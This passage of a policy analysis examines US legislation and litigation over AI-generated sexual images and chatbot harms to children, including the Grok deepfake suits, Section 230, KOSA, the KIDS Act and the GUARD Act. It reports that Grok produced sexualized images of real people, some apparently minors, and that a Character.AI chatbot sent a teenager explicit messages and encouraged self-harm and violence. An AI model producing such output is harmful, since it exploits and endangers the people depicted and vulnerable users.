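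The closest ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about scam advertisements. The court accepted that text and images produced by Meta's AI advertising tools could plausibly be Meta's own creation. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter called that conclusion unprecedented. Their firm, Katten, also cautioned in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true and that the decision does not bind other courts.

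### The Grok cases

Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has become the main test of the question. Its chatbot, Grok, works inside X, where a user could reply to someone's photograph, tag Grok and ask for an edit, and Grok would post the result publicly. X opened image generation to all its users in December 2025 and restricted it again on January 8, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Between those dates, one plaintiff posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and found a sexualized version the next day.

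The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. About 65% were photorealistic and sexualized, so the center estimated that Grok had produced 3 million such images, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A federal judge in Minnesota later quoted these figures, as Klasfeld reported in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (2026).

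The sample was large enough to make the 3 million figure statistically reliable. The figure for children rests on only about 100 sampled images, so chance alone could make it too high or too low by around a fifth. The Center also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, and did not establish how many images showed real people who had not consented. The total is therefore not a count of forgeries that would support a claim under the DEFIANCE Act, which requires nudity or sexual conduct.

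Private lawsuits began within days. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI on January 15. She argues that Grok is a defective product, a theory Baldocchi discusses in *Defective by Design?*, and that Section 230 does not apply because Grok's output is xAI's own creation. xAI sued her in Texas for bringing the case in New York, and that suit was still pending in August, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee brought a class action in California. Miller (2026) identified it in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* as a possible test of Section 230. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the suit has since added plaintiffs and a second defendant, the image-model company Stability AI.

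xAI blames the users. In July it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material, the first such case it had brought, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX, has said that it tightened protections promptly and that people who try to make such images should face prosecution.

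As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers Grok's images. The decisions so far concern procedure. On September 28, the judge in the women's class action refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Passing the DEFIANCE Act now would probably not help these plaintiffs with images from January, because the bill has no clause covering past conduct and courts presume that new civil liability applies only to later acts.

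State attorneys general have instead used consumer-protection law. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. Virginia alleged that the companies had removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to win users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Because these claims concern the companies' own design and marketing, they are harder to describe as claims about users' content.

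New Mexico followed on December 1. Its 83-page complaint names Musk personally and alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of New Mexicans, including children, after employees, testers and users had warned of the danger (Faisal, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, 2026). The state wants $5,000 for each willful violation (Bot Mutiny, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*, 2026). If the court counted 50 images as 50 violations, the penalty would be $250,000. That is trivial for a company of this size, so the state's requests for an injunction and the surrender of profits matter more.

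NCOSE, which had already urged the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate X, responded the next day in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. It called the suit a sign of "increasing backlash" and said Congress must also pass laws to prevent AI exploitation and give survivors justice.

### Whether to repeal Section 230

The most sweeping bill NCOSE supports is the Sunset Section 230 Act (S. 3546), which Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced on December 17, 2025, with eight cosponsors from both parties. It would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment. In NCOSE's *Sunset Section 230 Introduced* (2025), Dani Pinter of its Law Center argued that until repeal, platforms "have no incentive to make their platforms safe".

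NCOSE cites three cases in which it says Section 230 kept a victim from holding a platform responsible. Twitter told a boy that explicit images of him at 13 did not violate its policies. A man met a girl on Instagram and trafficked her for a year, and a convicted predator used Snapchat to groom a 12-year-old. None of these cases involves an image that a company's AI made. They support repeal for companies that host content or connect users, but they don't show whether victims of images made by Grok need it.

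Pinter's claim about incentives is also too strong. Platforms already face FTC penalties under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and courts have been narrowing Section 230 without Congress. In June 2026 Meta was asking a judge to overturn, under Section 230, a verdict that a young woman had won over social media addiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. In August the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued.

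Mike Masnick, a longtime defender of Section 230, explains in Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230 stories* why opponents of repeal consider that ruling so damaging. He argues that the provision's main benefit is ending baseless cases as early as possible. Without it, a small site could win every lawsuit and still be ruined by legal fees, so it would be safer to delete whatever anyone complained about. Fight for the Future, which backs the DEFIANCE Act, has also long opposed repeal, warning that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid being sued.

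Combining the two bills would make this danger more concrete. If Section 230 were repealed, a victim could argue that a network which ignored her complaint had "knowingly disclosed" the forgery and owed her $150,000. She would have a defendant who could pay, but Lummis's objection would also return, because networks would have a strong reason to treat every complaint as valid.

Repealing Section 230 is probably unnecessary for images that a company generates itself. If courts follow the reasoning in *Bouck*, the law doesn't protect those images now. If they reject it, Congress could exclude generated content and keep the rest of the law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such an exclusion in 2023. Ted Cruz, who later sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, warning that it could set back American AI.

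Repealing Section 230 would not remove the constitutional defense either. Minnesota now lets regulators fine companies up to $500,000 each time their tools "nudify" a real person, and xAI has challenged that law on free-speech grounds. A judge declined to suspend the law in September but called the constitutional issues complex, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI has filed a notice of appeal.

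A victim who gets past Section 230 still needs a law that makes the company liable. The DEFIANCE Act is poorly suited to this, because she would have to show that the company "knowingly" produced a forgery that its software made without any employee seeing it. The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025 and NCOSE supports, avoids that problem by treating AI systems as products. A developer could be liable for careless design, failing to warn of a danger, breaking an express promise about its product, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. The dispute would then be about whether the company could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it at a reasonable cost.

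Grok is a strong case for that approach, if the states can prove that xAI ignored warnings and dropped safeguards its competitors used. A developer would have a much better defense if it had reasonable filters and a determined user got around them, but it might have to go through a trial to prove that.

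## Requiring companies to protect children: the Kids Online Safety Act and chatbot bills

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA, S. 1748) would require online services to reduce certain dangers to children in advance, whereas the AI LEAD Act would let victims sue only after an AI product had hurt them. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, lead the KOSA bill. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed a rival text, and the two chambers have not settled their differences.

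### What KOSA would require

As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) covers online platforms, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. To count as an "online platform", a service must predominantly provide a community forum for content that users make, as a social network does. The bill exempts email, internet access providers, schools, libraries and non-profits, among others.

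The central provision is a duty of care, which requires a covered platform to "exercise reasonable care" in creating and running design features to prevent or reduce listed harms to minors. A design feature is anything that encourages minors to use the platform more often, for longer or more actively, such as endless scrolling, notifications or filters that alter a person's appearance. The duty applies only where a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributes to it.

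One of the listed harms is "sexual exploitation and abuse", which the bill defines by reference to existing federal crimes: coercion and enticement, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), trafficking children to produce such images, and child sex trafficking. The list also includes eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, drugs and gambling.

These definitions leave gaps for deepfakes. The bill counts only people under 17 as minors, so it would not protect 17-year-olds, whom CSAM law does protect. CSAM law also requires an image to show sexually explicit conduct, and a fake picture of a child simply standing undressed might not qualify. The bill's 2025 text could cover such a picture as severe online harassment, which it lists as a separate harm. That may have changed when a Senate committee amended the bill in August 2026. The summary of the amended version in the Congressional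 Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) mentions threats of physical violence but not harassment.

The FTC would enforce the duty of care and could seek civil penalties. Under the 2025 text, state attorneys general could sue over other parts of the bill, such as its required safety settings and parental tools, but not over the duty of care. Victims would get no right to sue, so NCOSE's description of the duty as "legally actionable" is true for the FTC but not for the families NCOSE represents.

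### Which AI services KOSA would reach

Suppose a 15-year-old boy uses an image generator built into a social network to make a sexually explicit fake of a 15-year-old classmate, and posts it there. The network is clearly a covered platform. The generator is probably a design feature, because it gives minors something to make and post, and the bill lists appearance-altering filters as design features. After the Grok episode, a company would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The dispute would be about reasonable care, for example whether the network had tested the generator and blocked requests to undress people.

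The network would have one textual argument, because the duty of care does not require a platform to stop a minor from "specifically requesting" content, and the boy's prompt was a request. The clause makes most sense as protection for teenagers who look things up. A court might well refuse to apply it where the request harms another child, but the wording does not settle the point.

A stand-alone companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or romantic partner, probably falls outside KOSA. It holds a private conversation with one user, so it is not predominantly a forum. The FTC could try calling it a "messaging application", which the bill doesn't define, but the term normally means an app that connects people with each other. A chatbot inside a social network is different because KOSA covers the network. NCOSE demanded federal rules in *Congress Needs to Enact AI Safeguards* (2025) after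 learning that Meta's policies had allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. KOSA could reach those conversations on Instagram but might miss identical ones in a separate companion app.

KOSA is least likely to cover stand-alone image tools. A nudify app fits none of the bill's four categories unless its main purpose becomes hosting a public gallery, and KOSA has no equivalent of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's clause on services that regularly publish non-consensual images. The bill would therefore do little about the apps in several of the school cases that NCOSE has presented to Congress.

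### NCOSE and the House version

On December 1, 2025, NCOSE (2025) called on Congress to reject a new House version of KOSA. Haley McNamara said the bill read "like a Big Tech Wishlist". NCOSE complained that House members had removed the duty of care, children's right to opt out of recommendation algorithms, and meaningful transparency reports. They had also added a broad preemption clause that would have displaced state child-safety laws. NCOSE judged the bill "worse than inaction" because children in some states would lose protections they already had.

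In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act, H.R. 7757), a package of 12 measures that included the House's KOSA. The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, argued that a lack of bipartisan agreement "cannot be an excuse for inaction", according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, replied that the bills would leave children less safe.

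NCOSE opposed the package. In *House Should Reject KIDS Act That Benefits Big Tech, Not Kids* (June 10, 2026), McNamara called it "a wolf in sheep's clothing" that would eliminate strong state protections. NCOSE pointed out that 44 attorneys general from both parties also opposed it.

Guthrie and Pallone then agreed on a revised text. It would override state laws only where they conflict with it, let states pass stronger protections for minors, and preserve state product-liability and injury claims. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) calls this a "federal floor". The House passed the package on June 29 by 267 to 117, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Because the leaders used suspension of the rules, the bill needed 256 of the 384 votes cast, only 11 fewer than it received.

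The revision addressed much of NCOSE's December criticism. It would let minors opt out of personalized recommendations and require platforms to undergo yearly independent audits and publish some of the results. NCOSE's June warning about state laws applies more to the earlier draft than to the text that passed. But the House still left out the duty of care.

| | KIDS Act, as the House passed it | KOSA, as the Senate committee amended it |
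|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Keep reasonable policies, practices and procedures to address the listed harms | Take reasonable care in design to prevent and mitigate the listed harms |
| Listed harms | Violent threats; sexual exploitation and abuse; drugs, alcohol and gambling; financial deception | The same, plus eating disorders, suicidal behavior, depression, anxiety and compulsive use |
| Services under the main duty | Social platforms | Social platforms, games, messaging apps and video streaming |
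| Chatbots | Must make certain disclosures to minors | No specific rules; separate bills deal with them |
| Age verification | Pornography sites must verify ages; the KOSA part does not require it | Not required; a separate bill covers pornography sites |
| State laws | Displaces only conflicting laws | CRS notes no difference |

Both texts list sexual exploitation and abuse, so the Senate's longer list adds little to NCOSE's cause. The wording of the duty matters more. A network that added an image generator might satisfy the House text with a rule against fake sexual images, a reporting form and enough moderators to enforce it. Under the Senate text, the FTC could also ask whether it was reasonable to release the generator without a filter. The difference between the texts may be smaller than NCOSE suggests, since a court could read "practices and procedures" to include testing a product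 before launch.

McNamara's claim that the KIDS Act "will do nothing" to protect children from sexual abuse is too strong. The House bill is tougher in one respect, because state attorneys general could enforce all of it, including the duty to address sexual exploitation. That would matter if the FTC chose not to act.

Other children's advocates saw the House vote as progress. Fairplay (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against commercial exploitation of children, welcomed it as "an important step" and credited bereaved parents with securing the change on state laws, but still wanted a duty of care. Fifteen children's and medical groups also backed the package, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Fairplay and NCOSE want much the same law, so they seem to disagree about tactics. A partial bill can start negotiations, but it can also let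 Congress turn to other issues. KOSA's sponsors took the harder line, calling the House text "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in a release from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026).

The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote on August 5. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reported the vote as unanimous. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, said the committee would seek passage on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House. Neither chamber appears to have voted again on KOSA or the KIDS Act by early December 2026.

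### Lawful speech and age checks

Civil-liberties groups argue that a duty of care would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. A platform cannot easily prove that its recommendations did not worsen a teenager's eating disorder, but it can lower its risk by hiding everything on the subject, including advice on recovery. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute told Liu that the bill lets the government define protected content as dangerous to minors.

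The sponsors responded to critics in the bill itself by applying the duty to design features rather than individual posts. The bill does not require platforms to stop minors from searching for content or from finding information on how to prevent the listed harms. It also bars government bodies from enforcing the duty on the basis of a viewpoint that users express in protected speech.

These limits answer part of the objection. For instance, they would stop the FTC from punishing a network for carrying posts in favor of gay rights. But a cautious network could still choose to hide a whole subject, and a recommendation system is hard to separate from the content it recommends. The limits did not reassure Senator Edward Markey, who sits on the committee. In his office's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), issued on the day of the vote, he warned that officials could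 turn the law against LGBTQ+ young people and said the present FTC was already targeting transgender children.

The objection is weakest for the harms NCOSE cares about most. CSAM is already illegal, and a platform that removes some lawful material along with it does little damage to public debate. Congress could therefore limit the duty of care to sexual exploitation, which would avoid the hardest speech questions. But the bill would then lose the protections against depression and compulsive use that other KOSA supporters want.

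The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed even the House's milder text. The ACLU's *Oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act)* (2026) gives the example of a filter that deletes addiction-recovery advice because it shares keywords with posts that might lead children to drink. The letter also raises privacy objections. Many of the bill's duties apply when a platform knew or "should have known" that a user was a minor, and the ACLU argues that the only sure way to avoid liability is to check everyone's age. Adults without identification would then lose access, and others might stay away for fear that a data breach would expose their browsing.

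Both versions of KOSA include a clause stating that they do not require age verification. The clause would protect a platform from a direct order to check ages but would not remove the incentive to do so. The Senate bill has a similar problem because its safety settings apply where circumstances fairly imply that a user is a minor. It would direct the FTC to publish guidance on what that means, which might reduce guesswork for platforms.

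The SCREEN Act, part of the KIDS Act, requires pornography sites to check users' ages. It applies to sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, according to *KIDS Act*, from Rep. Cloud's office. The Supreme Court has upheld a similar Texas law, so this requirement has stronger constitutional support than age checks for general services. The Senate Commerce Committee backed a separate SCREEN Act 15 to 13 on party lines but must vote again because too few members attended in person, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

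### The GUARD Act and other chatbot bills

NCOSE supports the GUARD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal that would cover companion chatbots that KOSA would probably miss. It would require AI companies to check users' ages before letting them use a chatbot, and to keep minors from using AI companions. Chatbots would also have to remind all users regularly that the chatbot is not human and cannot provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

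The bill would also create criminal offenses, with fines of up to $100,000 for companies that make or provide chatbots that solicit or exploit minors, or that encourage suicide, self-harm or violence, according to NCOSE's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI*. A single fine of that size would mean little to a large AI company, so the age checks and the ban on companions would probably change its behavior more.

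NCOSE relies mainly on accounts from families. In one, a mother found that a Character.AI chatbot had sent her teenage son sexually explicit messages, encouraged him to hurt himself and suggested killing his parents. He now lives in a psychiatric treatment center. Such messages are good evidence that the product could behave dangerously with a child, but weaker evidence of how often it does so or how much of a child's illness it caused. NCOSE goes further than this evidence when it states as fact that chatbots "coerced children into committing suicide".

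The ban's scope depends on what counts as an AI companion. NCOSE explains the term as a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can simulate emotional interactions such as friendship. Almost any general-purpose chatbot can do that if a user asks, so a broad reading could bar a 16-year-old from a tool she uses for homework. Limiting the ban to products designed for companionship would leave out some of the conduct NCOSE describes, because one of its examples involves ChatGPT.

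In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticizes age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas carried over from social media policy. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. NCOSE can reply that parents in its cases did not know what the chatbot was saying. It can also point to Character.AI, which announced after the bill's introduction that it would end open-ended chats for minors on November 25, 2025. The company was already facing several lawsuits, so the bill may not have been the main reason.

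On April 29, 2026, NCOSE (2026) and RAINN urged Congress to pass the GUARD Act "as proposed by its sponsors". The Senate Judiciary Committee was scheduled to consider the bill the next day, and it approved the bill that spring. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

A competing bill, the CHATBOT Act by Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz, would leave the decision to parents. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account, and parents could supervise its use. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to keep obscene material from minors. The Commerce Committee approved the bill on August 5 alongside KOSA. The House's KIDS Act takes a lighter approach. Under the version a House committee approved in March, chatbots would have to disclose that they are AI, suggest a break after three hours of continuous chat, and not pose as doctors or therapists.

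None of these chatbot bills is a good fit for nudify apps, which do not hold conversations.

### State AI laws and the push to block them

While these bills are pending, states have been writing their own rules, and NCOSE has opposed federal attempts to stop them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the budget bill of the moratorium on state AI laws that Price had criticized in May. In November, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill, and NCOSE opposed that too.

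On December 10, NCOSE (2025) objected to preemption clauses in 11 child-safety bills that a House subcommittee was about to consider. The clauses concerned online protections for children, but McNamara's argument also applies to preemption of AI laws in general. Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot reasonably comply with rules that differ from state to state. McNamara answered that most American industries already do, and that technology companies have more money than most. This is persuasive for the largest firms, but a small developer would find it harder to follow dozens of different laws. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026.

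Congress left the bar out of the defense bill. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation that would preempt such laws but spare state protections for children. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

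Preemption returned to Congress in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The White House offered Congress its support for KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification in return for preemption of state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). Blackburn was working with the White House on such a package, which would preempt state laws in some subject areas.

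The trade would be awkward for NCOSE, which supports both KOSA and the NO FAKES Act but has fought every form of preemption. How much it would lose would depend on which state laws the package displaced. A broad preemption clause could override Minnesota's ban on nudification tools because that law is about AI. The clause would be less likely to reach the lawsuits against xAI in Virginia and New Mexico, which rely on general consumer-protection law. The dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since the previous December.
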